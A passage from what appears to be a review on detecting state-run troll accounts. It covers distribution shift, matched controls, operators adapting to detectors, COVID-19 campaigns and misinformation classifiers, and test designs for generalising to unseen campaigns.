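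An analyst cannot tell from unlabeled accounts alone which shift has happened. Tasche (2023) explains that different joint distributions of features and labels can produce the same distribution of features. To continue the invented example, suppose that 40% of trolls and 2% of genuine users post the hashtag, so that 2.5% of all accounts do. One month the figure rises to 3.9%. Trolls may have grown from 1.4% to 5% of accounts, in which case 51% of the hashtag's users are trolls. Alternatively, the share of genuine users who post it may have risen to 3.4%, in which case only 14% of its users are trolls. To tell these apart, the analyst needs either confirmed examples or an assumption about what stayed the same.

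### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how often a classifier can be wrong when its data changes:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ

Error here means the share of accounts the classifier gets wrong. The full version adds a term to allow for estimating d from a limited sample, and this term shrinks as the sample grows.

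The distance d depends on which rules the classifier could have learned. Any two of those rules disagree about some fraction of accounts in the old data and some fraction in the new. The distance d is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of rules. For example, one rule might flag users of the campaign hashtag and another might flag heavy link-sharers. If the old trolls all did both and the controls did neither, the rules agree on every old account, so the training data gives no reason to prefer either. But the rules disagree about every troll in the vaccine campaign.

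The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on the old and new data that any single rule can achieve. It is large when two operators' habits conflict. Tian and Rizoiu report that retweets made up 38% of the tweets in an IRA archive but only 14% in one from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. A simple rule that flags heavy retweeting may work on the first operator and fail on the second. A more flexible set of rules might contain one that works on both, which would lower λ, but it would also contain more pairs of rules that can disagree, which tends to raise d.

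To prove the bound, let h be the trained detector and h* the best single rule for both datasets. On the new data, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. This disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than on the old data. On the old data, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. Adding these limits gives the bound.

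Analysts can estimate a version of the distance without labels by training a second classifier to tell old accounts from new ones. The estimate ranges from 0, if this classifier does no better than guessing, to 2, if it makes no mistakes. The true d may be larger, because this method considers single rules and not pairs. Ben-David and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative. Classifiers trained on products at a greater estimated distance from clothing made more mistakes on clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, however, the distance alone was well above ½, so the bound guaranteed nothing better than guessing. The estimated distance is more useful for ranking new datasets by risk than for predicting an error rate.

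Estimating λ requires labels from the new campaign, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough of them would not need to adapt an old classifier. Ben-David and colleagues could ignore λ for product reviews because words of praise and complaint mean much the same whatever the product. Troll detection has no obvious equivalent to this shared vocabulary, since operators change their wording with each assignment.

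A detector can miss many of a new campaign's accounts even when they are similar to accounts in its training data. Tian and Rizoiu measured the distance between groups of accounts with their own metric, based on the emotion, type and timing of posts. Over 18 pairs of training and test groups, F1 tended to be lower when the distance was greater (the rank correlation was −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). The GRU's accounts were the closest to the IRA's, yet a detector trained on 12 campaigns, including the IRA's, missed 58% of the GRU's accounts at a 10% false-positive rate.

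Deleting whatever distinguishes old accounts from new ones, such as hashtags, would reduce the distance between the two datasets, but it may also delete what the detector needs to recognise trolls. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that a smaller distance does not help enough when no single rule works on both datasets. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an image-recognition example in which a network trained to represent images from two sources similarly had a much higher λ, the lowest combined error that a single rule can achieve on both datasets, than an ordinary network.

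The bound can also mislead when trolls are rare. If they make up 1.4% of accounts in both datasets, a rule that flags nobody is wrong about 1.4% of each, so λ is at most 2.8% even if no useful rule exists. Using equal numbers of trolls and controls avoids this, because a rule that flags nobody is then wrong about half the accounts.

### Topic shortcuts and matched controls

Random users post about many subjects, while a campaign posts about a few. When the control accounts are random users, a classifier can therefore take a topic shortcut, separating the two groups by subject and learning little about the operator.

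Im and colleagues used random American accounts as controls, which allowed such a shortcut and helps explain why words were their detector's strongest features. The most distinctive terms included "fukushima2015", "ukraine", "nuclear" and "disaster". Two of the top five were common Russian words, which may reveal the writer's own language rather than the campaign's subject.

Tian, Zhang and Lau (2023) built *MetaTroll*, a detector that adapts to new campaigns from a few examples. They warned that with only random control accounts, the task would "degenerate into a topic detection task". A detector that had learned topics would fail on their test campaigns because the topics were different. They trained on six campaigns and tested on four others, and none of the three most common hashtags in any test campaign was among the top three in a training campaign. The top hashtags included #SavePalestine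 and #MAGA in the training campaigns, and #Xinjiang and #StopTerrorismInSyria in the test campaigns.

The remedy is to choose controls who discuss the same subject. Tian and colleagues listed the popular hashtags that together covered 75% of a campaign's posts and looked for other users who had posted them. In the worked example, the old hashtag added 3.00 to a user's score because it was 20 times as common among trolls. If the controls use it as often as the trolls do, the ratio is 1 and the hashtag adds nothing. The detector then relies on link-sharing and other habits, so the troll's score stays the same when the subject changes, and the sincere user's score no longer depends on the hashtag.

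Tian and colleagues used equal numbers of trolls and controls, but matched only half of the controls and drew the rest at random. A program that identified the campaign's subject perfectly and used no other information would classify all the trolls and random controls correctly and all the matched controls incorrectly, for an accuracy of 75%. Their detector averaged 76% on new campaigns after being given five labeled accounts of each kind. It may have reached that figure in another way, but only separate results for matched and random controls could show this.

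Seckin and colleagues matched all of their controls by hashtag and date, and they list several differences that remain:

- **Unmatched hashtags.** In the median campaign, the controls used only 31% of the trolls' hashtags, and in one Iranian campaign only 3%. A classifier can still recognise the rest.
- **Trolls without hashtags.** Every control had to use a campaign hashtag, but some trolls may never have used any. A classifier could learn that an account without hashtags is suspicious.
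- **Length of history.** The archive holds each troll's whole timeline, while the controls have at most 100 posts from a matching date. One Chinese campaign has about 2,700 posts per troll and 42 per control, so merely counting posts would separate most of them.
- **Mislabeled controls.** A popular hashtag such as #crypto also brings in very active users and commercial spammers. The dataset treats the spammers as genuine, so a detector that notices their coordination gets a false positive for it.

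A researcher can reduce the difference in length by selecting trolls and controls with similar periods of activity. Position is harder to match because people who use a political hashtag may support or oppose the message, while a campaign usually takes one side. A classifier could therefore learn to flag that side. Matching also creates a covariate shift if the detector later scans the whole platform, where most users have never posted about the subject.

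Even without the topic shortcut, a classifier can still learn traits specific to one operator. Tian and Rizoiu matched their controls by topic and activity, but their detectors still did badly on unfamiliar state actors. The habits that distinguish one operator's trolls from other people discussing the same subject, such as the IRA's retweeting, may be as temporary as its hashtags.

### Operators who react to the detector

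*Who Let The Trolls Out* (2018), an early comparison of Russian and Iranian trolls, found that the trolls changed their behaviour over time, and warned that even a perfect classifier for one campaign might miss later ones. *TrollHunter2020* (2020), a system that tracked that year's US election, attributed such changes both to new polarising topics and to detection. Moving trolls to new topics is a form of passive drift, while changing their behaviour to evade detection is reactive change.

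Passive drift is unrelated to the detector's weights, so a new assignment may remove the most useful feature, leave it alone, or even make the trolls easier to find. An operator trying to evade detection will look for the easiest change that gets an account below the threshold. In the worked example, the troll's log-odds are only 0.14 above that threshold. If the employee posts fewer links but keeps the hashtag, the score falls from 53% to 22%, and the campaign keeps its subject and audience. The operator could find such a change without knowing the weights by running several accounts with different habits and seeing which ones survive.

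Reactive change can also be harder to repair. After passive drift, the new campaign usually has its own marks, such as the vaccine hashtag, which a detector can learn from labelled examples. An operator who copies genuine users makes each feature about as common in trolls as in everyone else. Retraining then moves the features' weights towards zero, and the detector has no new features to use instead. If the imitation were complete, every account would score 1.4%, the share of trolls in the population. Moreno-Torres and colleagues add that an adversary can cause any kind of shift, so a defence against one kind may only lead the operator to switch to another.

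Operators want an audience as well as safety from detection, and imitating genuine users completely makes it harder to attract one. Tian and Rizoiu studied this conflict with simulated troll accounts. For each post, a program chose the emotion, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait, and a language model wrote the text. One program trained first against a fixed detector and then solely to evade a second detector, which was learning at the same time. The program learned to wait longer between posts and retweet less, and both changes brought it closer to genuine users. A separate fixed detector needed an average of 9.1 steps to reach a decision about this program, compared with 3.2 for one that copied archived trolls.

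Another program was trained only to attract reactions. It retweeted about once a minute in highly emotional language, while the program that copied the archived trolls waited about ten minutes and used milder language. This made the reaction-seeking program easier to catch, and the fixed detector's performance against it rose from 0.73 to 0.92 over the program's training. The tactics that attract an audience were the ones the archived campaigns had used and the detector had learned.

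The conflict between avoiding flags and gaining engagement was weaker for a program that had already learned to evade detection. When the first program trained for both goals, its advantage in avoiding flags fell only from 32 to 29 percentage points, while its predicted engagement rose. The engagement predictions came from a model, not real readers. The programs also practised over many rounds and received feedback after each post on whether the detector was still monitoring them, whereas a real operator may learn nothing until the platform suspends an account. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how quickly operators adapt. It also leaves out some of their best options, such as buying old accounts or paying real influencers, as Storm-1516 does.

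## The pandemic as a test case

COVID-19 gave state operations and genuine users a new subject at the same time. A detector trained on older campaigns then had to distinguish trolls using unfamiliar vocabulary from millions of sincere people who had begun posting constantly about the same subject. Very few studies have measured the effect directly by running an old detector on newly exposed pandemic campaigns. Most measurements come from programs that detect false claims, which is a different task from detecting trolls.

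### Campaigns that took up the virus

In May 2020 Twitter removed 23,750 accounts that it attributed to the People's Republic of China, and in June it published their 348,608 tweets. *Sockpuppets Spin COVID Yarns* (Miller, Molter and colleagues, 2020) reports that technical evidence linked the accounts to the operator of about 200,000 accounts suspended in August 2019. Another 150,000 accounts had amplified the 23,750, according to CyberScoop, but Twitter left these out of the public files.

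That omission affects what an outsider can conclude. *Understanding the Communist Party of China's Information Operations* (Dube, 2021) used the public files and concluded that the network existed to amplify other people's content. Retweets made up 52% of the network's tweets, and 22 of the 25 accounts it mentioned most were outside the set. But Twitter described the same accounts as the core that others amplified.

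Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of June 2020 Twitter takedowns linked to China, Russia and Turkey* (2020) lists COVID-19 as one of the campaign's four subjects, along with the Hong Kong protests, the exiled billionaire Guo Wengui, and Taiwan. Tweets about COVID-19 increased in late January and peaked in late March. Most of the accounts were created only weeks before they began tweeting, but some dated from September 2019 and did not tweet until March.

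The accounts changed their message as the outbreak grew. Until early February they accused Hong Kong's activists of exaggerating the threat, according to a news report reposted by the Central Tibetan Administration. By March the accounts were praising China as a "responsible big country" and urging the United States to learn from it. The Nation's *Twitter removes almost 25,000 accounts* reports that most tweets were in traditional Chinese, some with characters used only in Cantonese, because the campaign was aimed at Hong Kong and Chinese speakers abroad. The accounts also posted a smaller amount of English content insisting that China had handled the virus better than Taiwan.

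Other pro-China activity looked different. The think tank ISD (2020) examined suspicious Twitter followers of two Chinese officials. Each account typically tweeted in three to five languages, and nearly 65% of the sampled tweets were replies, many of them to critics of China's response to the virus. The BBC found a Facebook network that included accounts once owned by people in Bangladesh. After somebody hijacked or bought these accounts, their posts switched to Chinese overnight.

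Russian outlets also took up the pandemic, but for a shorter time. CEPA, a policy institute, found that China repeated similar COVID-19 narratives throughout, while Russia's narratives changed and became less prominent as the Kremlin moved to new themes. CEPA studied officials and state media, so this may not hold for covert accounts. Not every operation followed the news. The accounts in the Russian and Turkish datasets that Twitter released alongside the Chinese one mostly promoted their own country's ruling party.

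### An election detector in 2020

Im and colleagues trained their classifier on the IRA's English-language accounts. Few of the words and phrases it relied on most could appear in a tweet written in traditional Chinese, and the English stop words would be missing too. The classifier also used the share of tweets in Chinese, but the training data had so few examples that this feature's weight would have meant little.

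The accounts also differed from the IRA's. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* reports that Twitter's 2018 release contained 2.9 million English tweets from 3,841 accounts, or about 755 per account. The Chinese set averages 15, which is too few to reliably measure an account's habits, such as its share of retweets or its use of links. Most of the Chinese accounts had fewer than ten followers and no profile description. They posted mainly between 8 am and 5 pm Beijing time, Monday to Friday, according to The Strategist's *Twitter data shows China using fake accounts to spread propaganda* (2020). A detector that had learned the IRA's hours would therefore have looked for activity at the wrong times.

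A few features might have carried over from earlier campaigns. The Chinese accounts retweeted heavily, as the IRA's had. Russian trolls had also posted both for and against vaccines before the pandemic, according to research summarised in *Effects of Pope Francis' Religious Authority and Media Coverage*, so health was not an entirely new subject.

The change in genuine users' behaviour would have caused false alarms. Graphika warned that in a crisis, ordinary activity can produce signals that analysts usually find suspicious, such as constant posting on one topic, viral hashtags and sudden changes in follower numbers. The Strategist adds that patriotic Chinese users, some of them probably sincere, post in coordinated patterns much like those of state-run networks.

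All of this is inferred from how the detector worked and what the campaigns looked like. *TrollHunter2020* made the same inference in 2020, predicting that a tool trained on Twitter's archive would "likely misclassify" most pandemic trolling, but did not test such a tool.

Three studies came closer to a test:

- **Turkey.** *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) trained a language model on the 2019 and 2020 tweets of 3,569 accounts from a Turkish takedown. F1 was 0.88 on accounts from the takedown and 0.71 on a second group, which Twitter had suspended without attributing them to anyone. The drop may overstate the detector's errors, because some accounts in the second group may not have been state-run. The test also concerned Turkish politics and not the virus.
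- **Coordinated groups.** Sharma and colleagues, in *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (2020), built a method that looks for accounts acting together. They checked it on 312 IRA accounts and 1,713 normal ones, where it reached an F1 of 0.73, according to *COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation Campaigns and Social Media Narratives* (2021). They then ran it on 119,000 accounts that had posted about COVID-19. Nobody had labelled the coordinated groups in that data, so they could only compare the results with Twitter's suspensions.
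- **Many campaigns.** Saeed and colleagues flagged up to 94% of the accounts in campaigns absent from their training data, but that figure does not isolate the effect of the pandemic.

### TrollHunter

Jachim, Sharevski and Treebridge (2020), in *TrollHunter [Evader]*, built a detector for the pandemic from the start. They collected 1.3 million tweets between January and March 2020 instead of using the existing troll datasets. Each tweet contained a term such as "coronavirus" or mentioned the World Health Organization or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

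Two researchers then spent about three weeks labelling 25,000 randomly chosen tweets as trolling or not. They looked for certain hashtags, certain topics (mostly rumours that health authorities had rejected, but also political hoaxes and partisan blame) and a strongly negative tone. They also considered whether the tweet was an original, a retweet or a reply. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

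A kappa of 0.83 is usually considered good, but trolling was rare in this sample. If each researcher marked about 3% of tweets as trolling, they agreed on 99% of all tweets, mainly because most were obviously harmless. They agreed on only about 72% of the tweets that at least one of them marked as trolling.

The detector used 43,120 features. Of these, 40,045 came from the words in the tweets and 3,057 from hashtags. The team designed the other 18 by hand to capture signs of trolling they had noticed while labelling. They then trained a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups, to distinguish trolling tweets from the rest. Because trolling tweets were rare, the team added artificial examples to the training data.

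In ten-fold cross-validation, TrollHunter reached 98.5% accuracy, 75.4% precision and 69.8% recall. From these figures one can work out the share of trolling tweets, π. The detector misses 30.2% of them. For every trolling tweet it finds, it also raises 0.246/0.754 false alarms. Together these errors make up the 1.5% of tweets it gets wrong:

0.015 = 0.302π + 0.698π × 0.246/0.754 ≈ 0.530π

So π is about 2.8%, close to the 3% that Jachim and colleagues give. In a sample of 25,000 tweets, the results would look like this:

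| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as trolling | 494 | 214 | 708 |
| Labelled as not trolling | 161 | 24,131 | 24,292 |

TrollHunter labels 98.5% of tweets correctly, 1.3 percentage points more than the roughly 97.2% a program would get right by flagging nothing. Its precision and recall imply an F1 of 0.72, but the paper reports 0.687, perhaps because it averages the F1 of ten separate tests. The detector missed 30.2% of trolling tweets. The paper gives this figure as 24.6%, which is the share of flagged tweets that were not trolling.

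Even the precision and recall may overstate how well the detector works, because some of its features repeat the labelling rules. The researchers looked for particular hashtags, rumours and a negative tone when they labelled tweets, then gave the detector features for the same things. A high score therefore partly shows that the detector learned to apply their criteria. Jachim and colleagues expected performance to decline as politics and tactics changed, but they could not measure the decline because their training and test tweets came from the same three months.

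They also found that rewording trolling tweets made the detector much less accurate.

### From judging accounts to judging claims

TrollHunter's labels describe a tweet's content. Jachim and colleagues state that they were concerned only with whether a user was "tweeting trolling content", not with whether the user was a troll. Their definition of such content requires an intent to deceive and create conflict, but a labeller who sees only a tweet's text has to guess at intent.

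The guess will often be wrong for people who are sincerely angry or doubtful. The hashtags that counted towards trolling included #TrumpVirus, #BoycottChina and #DefenseProductionActNow. A nurse without a mask might well have used the last one in March 2020, because it refers to a law that lets the US government direct industrial production. One hand-designed feature picked out tweets that mentioned chloroquine, a malaria drug then widely promoted as a cure, together with a word such as "efficacy" or "medicine". A doctor explaining that the drug had no proven effect could easily have used the same words. No single feature decided the result, but the team acknowledged that they might label honest posts as trolling. They also warned that people with opposing politics might disagree about which tweets were trolling, so a detector would have to separate "your trolls" from "our trolls".

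The next version, *TrollHunter2020*, focused even less on accounts. It looked for "trolling narratives", which could include politicians' statements and posts by ordinary users who repeated them. It counted how often the ten most common nouns and ten most common verbs appeared together in tweets about an event, then plotted the associations for an analyst to interpret. The main attraction of judging content is speed, since this method needs as few as several dozen tweets and nobody has to wait for Twitter to ban an account. But without labels, an analyst cannot measure the method's error rate, or tell from the plot whether a narrative came from a troll farm or a politician.

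Chang and Lin (2021), in *Detecting Propaganda on the Sentence Level during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, show how badly this can go wrong. They wanted to find accounts that spread Chinese government propaganda. They trained a language model on 15,371 Reddit post titles, labelling each "pro-China" or "neutral" according to the forum it came from. The pro-China forums included one about communism. The model separated the two groups with 89% accuracy on Reddit.

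Chang and Lin then ran the model on 7.5 million English tweets about COVID-19 from March 2020. It labelled 4.6 million of them, or 62%, as pro-China. The phrases that distinguished this group included #moneyforthepeople, from a petition to pay every American $2,000 a month, and hashtags about politics in Pennsylvania and Texas. Chang and Lin concluded that the pro-China group used more calls to action on issues not necessarily related to China. More likely, the model had learned to recognise political demands, which were common in the forums labelled pro-China, and was flagging Americans who were asking for financial help.

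False claims about the virus were no better a guide to who ran an account. Graham, Bruns and colleagues (2020), in *Like a virus*, searched 25.5 million tweets for coordinated accounts and found that those spreading the claim that the virus was a Chinese bioweapon were mainly pro-Trump, conservative or QAnon (an American conspiracy movement) accounts. The Chinese campaign often made no checkable claim. One of its five most popular tweets, quoted by Dube, said that viruses have no borders and that no country can survive alone, and only the hashtag #USAVirus hinted at the tweet's purpose.

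### Misinformation classifiers on pandemic claims

Fact-checkers quickly produced labelled examples about COVID-19, so researchers who study false claims could run the test that was rarely run on troll accounts. These researchers' classifiers use only text, so the results suggest how a troll detector's word features might perform but provide little evidence about its behavioural features.

Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Domain Adaptation for Early Misinformation Detection*, trained a language model on each of five pre-pandemic datasets, covering encyclopedia facts, news articles, celebrity gossip, politicians' statements and social media rumours. They then tested each model on three COVID-19 datasets. The table gives the average balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of false claims a model catches and the share of true claims it clears. Guessing would score 0.5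 on this measure.

| Test set | Trained on older data | Older data, then adapted | Trained on the same COVID-19 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAID (2020) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Constraint (2021) | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| ANTiVax (2022) | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Models trained on older material were barely better than guessing on pandemic material, and adapting them recovered only part of the loss. The failure did not show in ordinary accuracy. A model trained on older news articles classified 90.6% of CoAID, a COVID-19 misinformation dataset, correctly, but 90% of the items in it are true, and the model's balanced accuracy was exactly 0.5, the same as chance.

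A model's score on its own dataset was a poor guide to how well it would transfer. The model trained on politicians' statements scored 0.61 on those statements but 0.73 on Constraint, the best result of any unadapted model. The model trained on social-media rumours scored 0.86 on its own data but 0.48 on Constraint. Yue and colleagues attribute differences in transfer mainly to how similar the datasets are and to their shares of false claims, but the rumour model transferred poorly even though its dataset and Constraint both consist of short social-media posts.

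Detectors can fail on new data even when it covers the same subject as their training data. Suprem and Pu (2022), in *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, trained models on each of nine fake-news datasets, many of them about COVID-19, and tested each model on all nine. The fully trained models averaged 0.86 on their own dataset and 0.55 on the others. They did better on new texts whose internal representations overlapped with those of the training texts. Knowing more pandemic vocabulary may not help much. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*, compared fifteen models on five COVID-19 datasets and found no significant advantage for those tailored to the subject.

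Public debate also changed within the pandemic. In *Navigating the Kaleidoscope of COVID-19 Misinformation Using Deep Learning*, Chen and Hasan (2021) trained models on CoAID data from May 2020 and tested them on data from July, September and November. "Mask" became a common word in July, "school" and "travel" in September, and "Trump", "Fauci" and "vaccine" in November. BERT, a widely used language model, classified 98% of tweets correctly in July and 94% in September, but it found only 8% of the false tweets in July and none in September. In November it found all of them, though half of the tweets it flagged were true. That recovery probably means little, because true tweets outnumbered false ones by 96 to 1 that month and the score depended on a handful of examples. Chen and Hasan also call their estimates for tweets noisy.

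Another detector made the opposite mistake and flagged too many posts. Bang, Ishii and colleagues (2021), in *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, trained a model on 6,420 posts about COVID-19. Its F1, averaged over true and false posts in proportion to their numbers, was 98% on other posts from the same collection but 34% on a second collection of tweets about COVID-19. In the second collection, the model caught 99% of the false tweets but cleared only 20% of the true ones, wrongly flagging about 137 of 172. The 99% is uncertain because that test set had only 28 false tweets, but the false alarms are too many to be due to chance.

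The most common words in each collection suggest a cause. In the training data, true posts were full of official statistics, with words like "cases", "tests", "deaths" and "total", while "virus" and "#coronavirus" were among the most common words only in false posts. In the second collection, they were among the most common words in true tweets as well. The model had probably learned to label posts as true if they read like health agency reports and false if they read like ordinary talk about the virus. Retraining it on just the 64 posts that had helped most on samples from both collections raised its score on the second collection to 54%, but lowered its score on the first to 88%.

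## How to test a detector on campaigns it has not seen

A test score predicts a detector's later performance only if later accounts resemble the test accounts. Researchers choose test accounts in at least five ways, and the same detector can score about 0.9 with one method and no better than guessing with another. Readers therefore need to know how researchers chose the test accounts to interpret a detector's score.

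### Five test designs

The table lists the designs from easiest to hardest. An actor is the state or contractor behind a campaign.

| Design | Training data | Test data | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Part of one campaign | The rest of that campaign | The detector can help find the rest of a partly exposed network |
| Next month | One month of a campaign | The following month | The detector can follow a known campaign if it gets fresh examples |
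| Known actor, later campaign | An actor's earlier campaigns | A later campaign by the same actor | Some of the actor's habits survive a takedown |
| Unseen actor | Campaigns by several actors | A campaign by another actor in the same years | Different actors share some habits |
| Unseen actor, later period | Campaigns by several actors | A campaign by another actor in later years | The detector may work on the next unknown operation |

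Im and colleagues cross-validated their detector on the IRA accounts using a random split. The same organisation ran the training and test accounts in the same years, and one employee may have written for accounts in both groups. The word "fukushima2015" was therefore as useful in the test as in training. A random split is still worth running, because a detector that fails it is unlikely to pass a harder test. But a good result on a random split cannot show whether the detector learned the operator's habits or only the topics assigned that year.

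In a next-month test, the detector learns only from posts written in the month before the test period. The two months usually differ little, because staff, subjects and most accounts carry over. A stricter version tests the detector only on accounts that did not post in the training month. Both versions assume that somebody confirmed almost immediately which of the training month's accounts were trolls. A platform's own investigators may sometimes manage that, but outsiders had to wait until October 2018 for Twitter's files of the IRA's posts from the 2016 election.

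To test on a later campaign by a known actor, a researcher could train on the IRA accounts published in 2018 and test on the network in Ghana that Twitter removed in 2020. The themes were similar, but the staff, phones and profiles were new. Release dates can be misleading because the archive holds accounts' entire timelines. Tian and Rizoiu describe a file of GRU accounts, released in February 2021, whose tweets go back to 2013 and come mostly from 2016 to 2020. It overlaps by several years with their IRA file, which covers 2009 to 2018. To measure the effect of time, a researcher has to split the data by the date of each post.

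To test a detector on an unseen actor, the researcher removes every campaign by one actor, trains on the others, tests on the removed campaigns, and repeats this for each actor. The repetition matters because actors differ so much. Five thousand accounts from one Chinese campaign give a precise score for that campaign, but they are only one example of what an unfamiliar actor might do. The lowest score across actors is often more useful than the average, since nobody knows which kind of actor will come next.

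The result also depends on who counts as the same actor. Tian and Rizoiu treat the Ghana and Nigeria network as an actor with no campaigns in the training data, although people associated with the IRA ran it. This is a reasonable test of how well a detector works on new staff in a new country, but it is weaker evidence of how well it works on a new sponsor.

Testing on an unseen actor in a later period comes closest to real use. If the detector fails, this test alone cannot show whether the new actor or the passage of time caused the failure, so it helps to run the easier tests on the same detector. Like every test on archived data, it also leaves out trolls who were never caught and deliberate evasion.

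### Leaving one botnet out

Researchers who study social bots had already worked out a procedure for this kind of test. In *LOBO* (2018), Echeverría and colleagues proposed to "leave one botnet out", a botnet being a group of bots under common control. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide each class of bots at random, putting 70% in a training set and 30% in a test set.
2. Choose one class as the target and train a detector without any examples of it.
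3. Test this detector on the target's 30%.
4. Train a second detector that does have the target's training examples, and test it on the same 30%.

The second detector shows how hard the target botnet is to find even with examples from it. Suppose it finds 95% of the target's bots and the first detector finds 60%. Lacking those examples then lowers the detection rate by 35 percentage points. If the second detector finds only 65%, the main problem is that the features do not describe this botnet well, and more examples of other botnets are unlikely to help much.

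The paper assumes that the test is a proxy for generalisation, which is reasonable if the next botnet differs from the known ones about as much as they differ from one another. For troll detection, the researcher also has to decide whether to leave out one campaign or all of an actor's campaigns. Twitter released several sets of Iranian accounts, so a detector tested on one set may have been trained on the others.

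*BotSSCL* (2024), a later bot detector, shows why such a score should be reported with a simple baseline. Its F1 was about 67% when it was trained on either of two datasets and tested on the other, and the researchers concluded that it generalised well. But if half the accounts in a test set are bots, a program that flags every account also gets an F1 of 67%, with 50% precision and 100% recall. Whether the result is good therefore depends on the share of bots in each test set.

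### Following a campaign from month to month

In *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations*, Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) tested how long a detector trained on a campaign stays useful. They used about 8,000 troll accounts and 7.2 million posts from Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns aimed at the United States. The data came from Twitter and, for one of the Russian campaigns, from Reddit. They used average Americans and politically engaged Americans as controls.

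They trained a new classifier for each campaign and each month. Alizadeh told Wells, in *Tracking disinformation using "digital fingerprints"*, that the aim was to "simulate the real world" by checking what such a system could have found in 2016. The five tasks were to find:

1. the rest of a campaign's activity in the same month
2. its activity in the following month
3. posts in the following month by accounts that were new to the campaign
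4. activity in a different data release from the platform
5. activity on a different platform

The classifier judged single posts that contained a link, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores for whole accounts. Some features described the post itself, such as its length, its timing and whether it linked to a news site. Others described how the post related to what people were sharing at the time, such as whether it linked to one of the 25 political sites that trolls shared most. Trolls and ordinary users both linked to local news, but the trolls' posts tended to mention different people, such as Hillary Clinton instead of the local mayor.

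*Tracking Misinformation Campaigns in Real-Time Is Possible, Study Shows* (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2020) reports that classifiers could distinguish troll posts from others in almost all of 463 tests. One month of examples was usually enough to track a campaign into the next month, and the method also found accounts that had never been used before. Performance fell as the team tried to predict further ahead.

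Performance also varied by country. In the Guardian's *AI system detects posts by foreign ‘trolls’ on Facebook and Twitter*, Alizadeh gave rough scores of 99% for the Venezuelan campaigns, 90% or 91% for the Chinese one and 85% for the Russian one. The Venezuelan accounts were easy to find because they only retweeted certain people and topics. Some Russian accounts never discussed politics. They joined hashtag games or shared links to music downloads, perhaps to build an audience. The troll label applies to the whole account, so a classifier that judges individual posts has to recognise these apolitical posts too.

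*Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?*, by Alizadeh, Buntain and colleagues, offers an explanation for the good next-month results. An operation that needs many posts hires relatively low-skilled workers, trains them in what normal posts look like, and probably judges them all by the same targets, which would make their output consistent. If this is right, the consistency is specific to one workplace, and there is no reason to expect another contractor's staff to post in the same way.

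Even within a campaign, the useful features changed. Russian trolls used hashtags most in late 2015 and early 2016. In early 2016 they often linked to far-right sites, and in early 2017 they stood out for the odd way they linked to political sites. Russian activity also became harder to detect over time. The trolls may have changed tactics after people exposed them, but they also seem to have posted less in 2018, which would have left the classifier with fewer examples. The team found no stable set of features that would identify every campaign.

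These tests support a narrower claim than the title of Princeton's announcement. The method can follow a campaign in near real time once somebody has identified recent posts from it, but it cannot make the first identification. The controls may also have made the task easier, because a classifier can distinguish accounts that only retweet certain people from average Americans' accounts without learning much about who runs the former. Martin Innes of Cardiff University told the Guardian that it was "perhaps to be expected" that an algorithm could find similar content within a bounded dataset, and agreed with the team that the method was not yet ready for use on live operations.

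### From known campaigns to unseen ones

*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign* (2020) tested a classifier on future activity by known campaigns and on activity by unseen ones. For each day, the researchers built a coordination network of a campaign's accounts and calculated statistics describing it. They did the same for legitimate Twitter communities, whose members share interests and may also organise to spread a message. The paper argues that such communities are a more realistic comparison than random users. The classifier, trained on these daily statistics, reached an F1 of 0.98 on future activity by known campaigns and 0.71 on unseen campaigns. The score fell mainly because the classifier mistook more of the legitimate communities for state operations.

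Tian and Rizoiu ran a wider comparison on 20 Twitter campaigns, training on 12 and holding out eight. When they trained on a single actor, mean F1 on other actors fell to 0.55 or less, but detectors transferred much better between some pairs of actors than others. A detector trained on IRA accounts scored 0.72 on the GRU's accounts but 0.55 on Chinese ones.

The next table gives macro F1 on tests with equal numbers of trolls and controls. "In-domain" means new accounts from the training campaigns. The first six detectors come from earlier research. One of them, *IOHunter* (2024), combines a network of accounts with a language model. The last two rows show results for versions of Tian and Rizoiu's detector, trained once on archived campaigns.

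| Detector | In-domain | Known actor, later | Unseen actor | Unseen actor, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (account statistics) | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| BERT (text) | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Propagation network (spread of posts) | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| MetaTroll (text, adapts from few examples) | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Fused coordination graph | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
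| IOHunter | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Tian and Rizoiu, one training campaign | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Tian and Rizoiu, 12 training campaigns | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Every detector did worse on a later campaign by a known actor, worse still on an unseen actor, and worst on an unseen actor in a later period. BERT, for example, lost 22, 36, and 44 points, respectively.

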